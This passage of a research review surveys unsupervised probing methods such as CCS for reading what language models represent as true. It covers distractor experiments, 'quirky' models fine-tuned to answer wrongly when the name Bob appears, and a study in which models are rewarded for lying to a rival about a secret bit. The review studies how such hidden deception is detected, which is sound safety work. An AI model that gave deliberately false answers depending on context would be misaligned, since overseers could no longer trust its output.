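| Alice's word | Final word | Do they match? | Averaged prediction for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes (1) | positive |
| positive | negative | no (0) | positive |
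| negative | positive | no (0) | negative |
| negative | negative | yes (1) | negative |

In each pair, one text has matching words and the other does not, so the probe's two outputs sum to one, as the CCS loss requires. The averaged prediction always equals Alice's word. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that their results fit this explanation equally well. A model could detect matching words without representing anyone's beliefs.

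A third possible explanation is that the probes followed the answer the model was about to give. After reading that everyone copies Alice, a good predictor of text should expect the speaker to copy her too. This would still be a failure, because CCS was supposed to work even when the model's answer is wrong, but it would not mean that the probes had found another character's beliefs. Using the model's own answers as a baseline might have helped to distinguish these cases, but the experiment did not include them.

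The effect was weaker in the replication in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* than in the DeepMind experiments. On Mistral-7B, CCS scored only 56 per cent on sentiment when Alice's opinion was present, but few of the probes had learned her opinion. A stated opinion can thus prevent CCS from finding the right answer even when the probe does not learn that opinion. PCA scored 68 per cent and logistic regression 85. On the other models in the paper, Alice's opinion often distracted the probes.

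### Alice avoids companies

The third experiment did not state Alice's answer. The model saw three worked examples and then had to choose the topic of a fourth DBpedia text, which ended with Alice saying either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". In the default prompt, Alice answered all three examples correctly. In the modified prompt, she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", so she gave the wrong answer whenever a text was about one.

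Half of the texts to classify were about companies and half were about the other 13 topics. The researchers chose each probe's orientation using only the texts that weren't about companies. A probe that tracks Alice's opinions classifies those texts correctly and the company texts incorrectly, so choosing its orientation from all the texts could have reversed its answers and hidden this pattern.

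With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer for companies. They remained accurate on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct answer for companies. But a plot of the activations shows four clusters, separating the texts by the correct choice and by whether they are about a company. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA and k-means could also have found the wrong feature.

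Matching words can't explain this result, so it is better evidence that CCS can pick up a character's point of view. But the prompt makes it unclear which answer counts as true. Each text ends with a statement about what Alice says, and since she avoids the word "company", the accurate statement is the one in which she gives the wrong topic. A probe that follows Alice may therefore have identified the true sentence without identifying the topic. The experimenters wanted the topic, but the CCS loss doesn't encode that preference.

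The result appeared in only one of the three DeepMind models, Chinchilla. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60 per cent on the other topics with both prompts and did much better on companies, probably because the probe had learned mainly to recognise companies. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high with both prompts. The researchers suspected that repeating Alice's views would have changed this, but did not try it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports an attempt to reproduce the experiment on three further models, which also found high accuracy and no clear effect. An implied opinion can therefore mislead CCS on Chinchilla, but there is little reason to expect this in general.

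### Three ways to ask about common misconceptions

The fourth experiment compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, without planting a competing feature. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. The "professor" prompt first tells the model that Professor Smith has instructions to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. The TruthfulQA paper had already used this text to improve models' answers. The "literal" prompt keeps the instructions but leaves out the professor.

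On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and most results on T5-11B were at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the prompt's instructions shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge.

This argument is not conclusive, because CCS requires the model to work out whether a text is true while processing it, and an instruction to avoid myths might lead it to do so. The replication with Mistral-7B and a different set of claims, many also based on misconceptions, provides some evidence against this explanation.

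| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |

A supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the default prompt had not removed the relevant information from the activations. The instructions mainly changed how easy that information was to find without labels.

Someone using CCS on questions with unknown answers would have to choose a prompt without knowing which is most accurate. Even the most accurate prompt might not best reveal what a model represents as true, since the model may believe some of the myths. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a plain default prompt is not a safeguard.

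### Agreement between CCS and PCA

If CCS used a special property of knowledge that PCA ignores, the two methods might be expected to make different mistakes. The fifth experiment compared their answers question by question. Two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ and independent errors would agree on a share

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. The first term covers the questions that both get right and the second those that both get wrong. For two methods with 80 per cent accuracy, this gives $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$.

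CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every case. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the agreement as support for Scott Emmons's view that the consistency term contributes little.

But two methods can easily agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Some questions are harder than others, and even different methods tend to fail on the same ones, particularly if both use the same activations. PCA on paired differences also rewards something similar to consistency, as its formula shows. The agreement therefore fits the idea that the contrast pairs account for most of the methods' performance, but it would be more informative to know how often each method agrees with a supervised probe of similar accuracy.

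Accuracy comparisons support Emmons's view more directly. With the default prompts, PCA and k-means matched or beat CCS at most layers of Chinchilla, and k-means varied much less between seeds.

### The search for political beliefs

The DeepMind researchers had looked for probes that tracked other people's political beliefs, but mostly found inaccurate and inconsistent ones. Each claim in their dataset implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, so a probe that tracked the views of people with that stance should have made predictable errors.

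Farquhar and colleagues list five possible reasons for the result. CCS may not find such beliefs at all. They considered it moderately likely that Chinchilla, a model from March 2022, was too weak to detect the patterns, and moderately likely that the code had a bug. They thought it likely that the method had not found any robust direction. Finally, the probes did not generalize from the training claims to the claims used to interpret them, which may have been enough to cause the result.

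The experiments are much better evidence that CCS can miss the truth than that it finds the beliefs of simulated people. The probes that predicted Alice's stated opinion may have detected matching words, her dislike of companies misled CCS on only one model, and the political dataset gave no clear result.

### Planted features and ordinary data

An obvious objection is that these failures are artificial. Someone trying to find out what a model believes would have no reason to add "Banana" to half the questions. The planted features were also unusually clean, because the added words split the data into equal halves, were unrelated to the right answer and, in the first experiment, appeared exactly where the probe took its activations. On the default prompts for film reviews, CCS worked well.

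Farquhar and colleagues concede that users would not add such words, but reply that real data can contain patterns nobody has noticed. For example, some questions might begin with "What" and the others with "Why". The wording could also reflect a conceptual mistake by the people who wrote the questions. They would have no reason to look for a feature based on that mistake, and a low CCS loss would not reveal it.

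The objection doesn't affect what the experiments were designed to test, which was whether adding a feature can make CCS stop finding the right answer. The researchers assigned the distractors at random and could compare the results with unmodified prompts, so they could show that it can. One clear case is enough to refute the idea that the method finds truth whenever a model represents it. But planting a strong distractor in every pair can't show how often ordinary data contains one. The reply about unnoticed patterns raises that possibility without estimating how common it is.

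Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) later used more natural material in *Truth-value judgment in language models* to study how probes respond to the sentences before a claim. For instance, a description of children playing in water makes it more likely that the children are wet, while an unrelated sentence or random characters should make no difference. The probes generally responded to relevant context, but irrelevant context often changed their outputs too. This affected supervised probes as well as CCS, which indicates a wider problem than the lack of labels. However, a shift in a probe's output need not mean that the probe has learned a different feature.

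The most direct test so far is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school-level maths problems. The researchers added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the added feature was extra punctuation, and within two when it was a change of tense. Added features therefore differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy, and many unnoticed patterns may do little harm.

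Another experiment in the same study used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, so the competing feature was already in the data. All the methods tracked political leaning when the prompt was about it. Nearly all of them still matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about correctness. The exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes.

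This failure is closer to ordinary use because nobody had to insert the political leaning of the statements. Canavan and colleagues consider most of their datasets significantly more realistic than those in the DeepMind experiments. Still, they chose LIAR because it has a competing feature, so the result does not show how common such datasets are. Political leaning may also be much easier for a small model to detect than correctness. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested included prompting and probes trained on easy labelled examples, which suggests the problem is not specific to CCS.

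### What a later method should demonstrate

The planted features can also be used to test new methods. Farquhar and colleagues propose modifying the prompts in similar ways and measuring accuracy on the distractor as well as on the right answer. This can distinguish a probe that has learned nothing from one that has learned the distractor. The test requires known answers and a distractor the experimenter has thought of, so passing it doesn't guarantee success on new data.

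In their companion post, Farquhar and colleagues set two further requirements for methods that look for properties of knowledge. Researchers should show that the features they find do not also correspond to properties other than knowledge, and that they are specific to the model's own knowledge. High accuracy on ordinary benchmarks would not meet either requirement.

They also name three results that would substantially change their minds about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

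- evidence from a model's internal workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates
- a loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will identify the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

Interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs, might provide the first. In a talk about the work, co-author Vikrant Varma suggests using interpretability to look for structural differences between truth and other features that satisfy the same consistency conditions. The third would also help resolve a disagreement with Burns and colleagues. Varma and his co-authors think Burns and colleagues provided no evidence that the features CCS found included the model's own knowledge.

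## Tests on models trained to give wrong answers

To show that a probe finds what a model knows rather than what it writes, researchers need questions on which the two differ. Ordinary benchmarks are poor sources of such questions. When the model answers correctly, a probe that merely predicts its answer scores as well as one that tracks the truth, and when the model answers wrongly, researchers can't tell from the benchmark whether it knew the right answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that standard question-answering benchmarks were not designed to test a method when the model is untruthful, or on questions too hard for people to label. The misleading prefix in the original experiments was meant to make models answer untruthfully, but it clearly lowered the accuracy of only one.

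### A better score without hidden knowledge

A probe on a model's activations can get more questions right than the model itself, for example 75 per cent against 70. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gap means that the model knew the answers to the other five per cent and wrote something false anyway. They compared the confidence of the output and of the probe on each question, using two autoregressive models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and linear probes trained on correct labels. Their datasets were BoolQ, SciQ (science questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowd workers).

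| Dataset | Model | Output (%) | Probe (%) | Weighted average of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes were more accurate than the output every time, but they were rarely confident of the right answer while the output was confident of the wrong one. More often, at least one of the two was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging the two sometimes helped because each did better on some questions where the other was uncertain.

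Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. A calibrated predictor is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. The probes came close to this, while the models' outputs were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 difficult questions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 50 right. A probe that leans only slightly towards "yes" or "no" on each question might get 55 right, making it more accurate than the model even though it isn't confident in any of its answers. The calibrated baseline of Burns and colleagues corrects for a general preference for one label, but not for overconfidence on particular questions.

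The comparison also favoured the probes, which had learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. In a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) said that unpublished runs with a contrast-consistency objective had given the same kind of result, which would extend the explanation to methods like CCS.

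This does not rule out hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning may work partly by training a model to output information that its activations already contained. On CREAK, the probe was also confidently right in a significant number of cases where the output was confidently wrong, though the probe made many errors too. The output's accuracy on CREAK was at chance level, and Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt template per experiment, thought a better template might change the results substantially. Their results show that a gap of a few points in accuracy between probe and output, like the one CCS achieved in 2022, is weak evidence that a model has knowledge it does not output.

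### Models that err when "Bob" appears

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. (The DeepMind experiments also used the name Alice, but for a character whose planted opinions misled probes.) The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly or incorrectly, depending on the name.

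The first version of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from December 2023, covered only maths questions. Later versions have twelve datasets, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. In the geography questions, Bob takes the most populous city of a region to be its capital. In the book questions, he accepts any author with the right first name. For film and product reviews and similar texts, he goes by the presence of certain words. In arithmetic, he accepts a result if it equals the right one with the first digit raised by one:

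| Statement | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 31 = 56 | True | False |
| 25 + 31 = 66 | False | True |
| 25 + 31 = 57 | False | False |

Because of cases like the third row, Bob's answers are not simply the right answers reversed. The researchers trained eight models separately on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. The eight were Pythia in six sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. To change the original models as little as possible, the researchers used LoRA, a technique that adds a small adjustment to a model's weights.

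The main test is to train a probe on prompts with Alice and apply it to prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts the model's output matches the right answer, so the probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts the two differ, so a probe that tracks the right answer will still find it, while one that tracks the model's output will reproduce Bob's errors.

A stricter test trains the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the diamond vault, where people can label only the easy cases. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number in arithmetic questions, on population for cities, and on the number of reader ratings for books.

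### What the probes recovered

Mallen and Belrose measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a perfectly reversed one. In the latest version, from August 2024, the models' own output averages 0.89 with Alice and 0.53 with Bob. The share of this gap that a probe recovers is

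$$\frac{\text{probe with Bob} - \text{output with Bob}}{\text{output with Alice} - \text{output with Bob}}.$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.77 on Bob's prompts, for instance, recovers $(0.77 - 0.53)/(0.89 - 0.53)$, or about two-thirds.

The table also includes results on harder questions, taken from an earlier version that used the same twelve datasets. "Difference in means" is the direction from the average false example to the average true one. The PCA method is the clustering variant from Burns and colleagues.

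| Method | Share of gap recovered, Alice to Bob (%) | AUROC, Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions | AUROC on Bob's hard questions after training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 0.70 | – |
| Difference in means | 76 | 0.72 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 0.70 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

All these methods found many of the right answers that were missing from the models' output. Calibration cannot easily explain this, because in some datasets the output was systematically wrong. On addition with Bob, the output's AUROC was 0.26, well below chance, but CCS still recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

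CCS did worse than a supervised probe on the same contrast pairs, by 23 percentage points on average, but the difference varied with the task. On sentiment, CCS recovered 94 per cent and the supervised probe 92 per cent. On whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, CCS recovered 50 per cent and the supervised probe 91 per cent. The contrast pairs put every method that uses them at some disadvantage, because the probe is applied at the answer word, a position on which the fine-tuning had not trained the model.

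A tougher test used harder questions. On these, the output's AUROC was 0.80 with Alice and 0.59 with Bob. Difference in means reached 0.72, closing about 60 per cent of the gap, and CCS closed about a third. Difference in means also generalised best in the paper's first version, but in the latest version logistic regression on contrast pairs scores highest when the test moves from Alice to Bob without a change in difficulty.

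The scoring in these transfer tests was fairer to the baselines than in the original CCS experiments. The researchers used labels from Alice's prompts to fix each unsupervised probe's orientation, and did not correct probes that were reversed on Bob's prompts. They also scored ten million random directions, oriented the same way. The best matched the 0.80 that the output scored with Alice, and Mallen and Belrose calculate that only a few bits of information are needed to single out a direction that scores at least 0.75. This fits Burns's expectation that picking out truth takes little information, at least in models that had just been trained on the task.

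### Where the unsupervised probes failed

The last column of the table covers the use CCS was designed for, which is training on questions that nobody can answer. When Mallen and Belrose trained CCS and PCA on all the examples, including Bob's and the hard ones, both methods got worse. CCS fell from 0.66 to 0.61, barely above the model's own 0.59, even though the researchers used the right answers to choose its orientation. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, CCS fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

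Mallen and Belrose conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". CCS worked best when someone first selected prompts on which the model was truthful, which takes much the same knowledge as labelling. It is less clear why the larger training set hurt performance. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's output point the probe towards the same solution. Mixing the contexts separates the two and also adds variation between prompts.

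In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on two other models of about three billion parameters. BTLM is a transformer, the standard design for language models, while Mamba is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size through the text. CCS scored 0.70 and 0.71 on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones, but 0.54 on both models after training on everything. PCA's score fell by only about 0.02. On Mamba's sentiment task, CCS dropped from 0.98 to 0.51, which is chance, while PCA dropped from 0.98 to 0.97. Both methods used the same contrast pairs, so the CCS loss or its optimisation, rather than the pairs, caused the failure on these models.

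EleutherAI's attempt to improve on CCS had broadly similar results. It combined several criteria in one adjustable formula and tested different weightings on the quirky models. Averaged over all layers, rewarding consistency under negation hurt performance and rewarding spread helped, though all the effects were small. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for PCA, and EleutherAI did not consider this a convincing gain.

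One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to following the model's output when the name changed from Alice to Bob, and their performance on Alice's prompts predicted their performance on Bob's. A user could therefore test such a probe on trusted examples to judge whether it was likely to work elsewhere. A supervised probe could be excellent on Alice's prompts and still reproduce Bob's errors, depending on the layer.

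### Why the middle layers work best

Early layers carried little information about the answers. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the right answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on late layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance reached 95 per cent of its maximum. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90 on the training context, they would choose the first layer with an AUROC of at least $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. This rule requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

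Late layers can still encode the right answer when a probe fails to find it there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one of these models, Gemma-2-9B, a logistic regression trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the last layer, so it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

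The ally prompts have the same ambiguity as Alice's, so the first probe may measure either the true bit or the answer the task calls for. In the models whose last-layer probes were reversed, the same kind of probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, consistent with the results on quirky models. The remedy of training on both contexts is harder to use in practice because it requires correct labels for prompts on which the model deceives. It also doubled the training data. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may simply read a stored copy of the input.

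### How far this supports the original idea

Burns and colleagues hoped that a model's activations would contain the right answer even when its output was false. The quirky models' activations do contain it, and linear probes, often including CCS probes, can read the right answer from the middle layers. This is better evidence than the misleading prefix provided, because the experimenters knew that the models could answer the questions and controlled when the models would answer wrongly.

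Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also tended to predict Bob's answers in Alice's prompts, where the model's output was correct. The activations therefore seem to encode both characters' answers at once, with Bob's as the kind of rival truth-like feature that Farquhar and colleagues expected. Mallen and Belrose doubt that this extends to every character a model can imitate. Their models had to represent only two, on one narrow task, and the fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the original network.

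A probe may also find an answer that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers mirrored the activations along a probe's direction, so that "true" became "false", and checked whether the output changed. The difference-in-means direction affected the output more than logistic regression's did, but the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes generalised best.

The errors were simple and artificial. They followed a short rule, and the models answered truthfully unless a particular word was present. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model might instead always rely on a process that doesn't track truth but gives correct answers to every question people can check. There would then be no truthful context in which to train a probe. The questions also had answers that people know, and the models generally couldn't produce output that people would find hard to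 evaluate. As with the original datasets, a probe's success therefore doesn't show whether it found the model's own knowledge or what a well-informed person would say.

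## Repairs and successor methods, 2024 to 2026

Experiments in 2023 left two problems with CCS unsolved. It could pick up prominent but irrelevant features, and it was hard to tell whether it had found the model's own knowledge or human opinion. Researchers worked mostly on the first problem. Some changed how CCS prepares the activations or solves for the direction, while a group led by Anthropic researchers stopped using probes and searched for labels instead.

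### Normalising within groups of similar texts

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, from July 2024, changes the normalisation step. The method first groups contrast pairs with similar activations, then subtracts the "Yes" and "No" means and divides by the standard deviations within each group instead of across the whole dataset. To form the groups, the researchers average the two vectors of each pair and apply HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance.

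The film reviews ending in "banana" or "shed" show why this can help. According to Shah's explanation, the probes found the exclusive-or of the review's last word and the answer word. The table shows how the subtraction affects this feature and truth for texts with the answer "positive".

| Review | Last word | Exclusive-or, raw | Minus overall mean | Minus group mean | Truth, raw | Minus group mean |
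|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | banana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Favourable | shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable | banana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unfavourable | shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the overall mean does not reduce the variation in the exclusive-or. If the groups correspond to "banana" and "shed", subtracting each group's mean makes the exclusive-or constant, so no probe can use it. Truth still varies within each group because each contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

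The results on Mistral-7B, in per cent, fit this account.

| Test | CCS, usual | CCS, by cluster | PCA, usual | PCA, by cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words after the review | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Misconceptions, default prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Misconceptions, "professor" prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

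Five other models gave broadly similar results for the random words. The gains were smaller for Alice's opinion, and cluster normalisation made the probes worse on one model, Phi-2. Even where the repair worked, it did not always make the probe as accurate as the model's own answers. Mistral-7B was right 86 per cent of the time when asked about the reviews without any added word.

The repair also depends on which feature the groups follow. If the algorithm had separated the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones, every "positive" text in the favourable group would be true, and subtracting the group mean would erase truth just as it erased the exclusive-or in the table. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about knowledge, and calls for more work to test this. Averaging cancels the difference between the true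 text and the false one, but both contain the same review, so their average may still show whether the review is favourable. The method probably worked on the random words because they were more prominent than the sentiment, but a user who doesn't know what the distractor is can't assume it will be more prominent.

Cluster normalisation does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character, as its developers state in their abstract. When they tested it on the misconception prompts, the gap between the default and "professor" prompts remained.

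The attempt to reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies gave a result more favourable to unsupervised probes in general. When the worked examples showed Alice avoiding the word "company", Mistral-7B's output matched her behaviour, and its accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent. A PCA probe with no repairs still classified all of these texts correctly.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

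Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what the CCS loss optimizes for. They first measured how reliably CCS works by training it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using activations from Llama-2-7b. The table gives selected results in per cent. The last column shows the method they developed to replace CCS.

| Dataset and token | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | PCA | Eigenvalue method |
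|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, answer word | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI, answer word | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA, answer word | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |
| RTE, answer word | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 |

The starting point made almost no difference on several datasets, but on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like MNLI, the probe was useless or good depending on where it started. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as in the original experiments, may avoid some of the bad runs.

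Schouten and Bloem then trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, on five datasets where ordinary CCS did well. The confidence term alone gave accuracies between 81 and 100 per cent, and the consistency term alone between 60 and 70. This would be unexpected if the confidence term only served to rule out the useless solution of 0.5 for every text. The researchers therefore ruled out that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of $\theta$ and by removing directions in which the training data doesn't vary. Accuracy without the confidence term was still poor.

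They explain that the consistency loss can be tiny regardless of what the texts say. Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every text lies close to zero, so every output is close to 0.5 and any two outputs add up to about one. The confidence term prevents this by pushing the probe towards directions in which the activations vary widely. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. This preference for large spread also helps explain why CCS is vulnerable to prominent features, since it applies even when the paired texts differ along other directions.

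What matters, on this view, is how consistent a direction is relative to its spread. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two normalised texts of pair $i$ along a direction $u$ of length one. Perfect consistency requires $a_i + b_i = 0$ for every pair. Schouten and Bloem compare the spread of these sums with the spread of the individual texts:

$$\sum_i (a_i+b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

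The best direction makes this as negative as possible, so it maximises

$$S(u) = -2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

A pair adds to $S$ when its two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, and it adds more the farther they are from zero. PCA on paired differences maximises a criterion that contains the same term but also includes the squares $a_i^2$ and $b_i^2$, which increase with spread of any kind.

The two criteria can select different directions. Suppose two pairs of texts have the values (1, −1) and (−1, 1) along one direction, and (3, 0) and (−3, 0) along another, where only the first text of each pair varies. The squared difference for each pair is 4 along the first direction and 9 along the second, so PCA selects the second. The new criterion gives 2 per pair along the first direction and 0 along the second, so it selects the first, where the paired texts have opposite values. This may explain why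 PCA scored 51 per cent at the full stop in the cities dataset and the new method scored 99.

Finding the maximum needs no gradient descent. Substituting the definitions of $a_i$ and $b_i$ gives $S(u) = u^\top M u$, with

$$M = -\sum_i \left[\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^-)^\top + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\,\tilde\phi(x_i^+)^\top\right].$$

An eigenvector of $M$ is a direction $u$ that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, possibly reversing it, so that $Mu = \mu u$. The factor $\mu$ is its eigenvalue, and for a vector of length one it equals $S(u)$. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly. The method has no random starting point, so the same data always gives the same probe. Schouten and Bloem also tried the ratio of the two spreads instead of their difference and got similar accuracies.

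The method is more stable than CCS but not more accurate. It matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere its accuracy usually fell between those of the worst and best CCS runs. Its main advantage is that it returns a full list of directions with their eigenvalues. If the paired texts differ in only one respect, a single eigenvalue should stand out. One did on Amazon reviews, but the largest eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS depended on its starting point.

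COPA, the dataset of causes and effects from the original CCS experiments, shows one way this can happen. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem inspected the examples at the extremes of the top direction and saw that it separated pleasant options from unpleasant ones. The direction with the second-largest eigenvalue picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly more than the best CCS run. COPA is therefore an example of what Farquhar and colleagues had only argued was possible, a standard dataset in which a feature that nobody had planted or noticed ranks above the right answer, although identifying that feature as sentiment rests on inspecting extreme examples.

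Identifying the second direction as truth required the correct labels. A user can sometimes tell from the eigenvalues that several features compete, but not which features they are. Even a single large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that its direction represents truth, because other features, such as the exclusive-or of "banana" and the answer word, would also score highly on $S(u)$. Schouten and Bloem see the ability to find features other than truth partly as an advantage, because it lets researchers use the technique to study other properties. In one such study, they used statements that place cities in the right or wrong country, with and without "not". The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second showed whether the statement would be true without the negation, and the third detected the negation.

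### Measuring coherence under negation

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) developed measures of how coherent the CCS probe's outputs are, without changing the probe or trying to make it more accurate. They used pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In some pairs, the statements differ only by the word "not".

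The researchers complete each statement with "Yes" and with "No", so each pair produces four texts. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ for those on the harmful one. The contradiction index is

$$\text{CI} = s^+h^+ + s^-h^-.$$

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. It is about 0.17 when the outputs are 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one. It rises to 0.77 when the outputs are 0.85 and 0.15 for one statement and 0.88 and 0.12 for the other.

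The second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(s^+-h^-)^2 + (s^--h^+)^2\right]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(s^+-h^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(h^--s^-).$$

It is close to zero when the two match, and negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. It is about 0.001 for the first set of outputs above.

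Neither number is informative without the probe's accuracy. Sadiekh and colleagues give an example of a probe with no clear preference, whose outputs are 0 and 0.63 for one statement and 0.07 and 0.21 for the other. Its contradiction index is 0.13, lower than that of the well-behaved probe. The paper therefore also reports how often the probe separates safe statements from harmful ones. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28 per cent of the layers reached 75 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with 1.6 per cent of the layers in smaller models.

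As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 on average and the contradiction index by 0.32. Switching between the purely negated pairs and a set that also contained reworded pairs changed the two measures by only 0.03 and 0.07. They conclude that the measures reflect knowledge the models encode, not surface patterns. The control shows that the word "not" matters to the result, but it doesn't show what the probe has found. Harmful and safe are not the same as false and true, and a probe that followed what a polite person would say could score perfectly on both measures. Models trained to follow instructions scored better than others, but one would also expect this if the probe followed politeness, because developers train these models to prefer safe answers.

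### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) dispenses with both the probe and the contrast pair. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it in June 2025, with Collin Burns among the co-authors. The method searches for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on them. It gives a set $D$ of labelled examples the score

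$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

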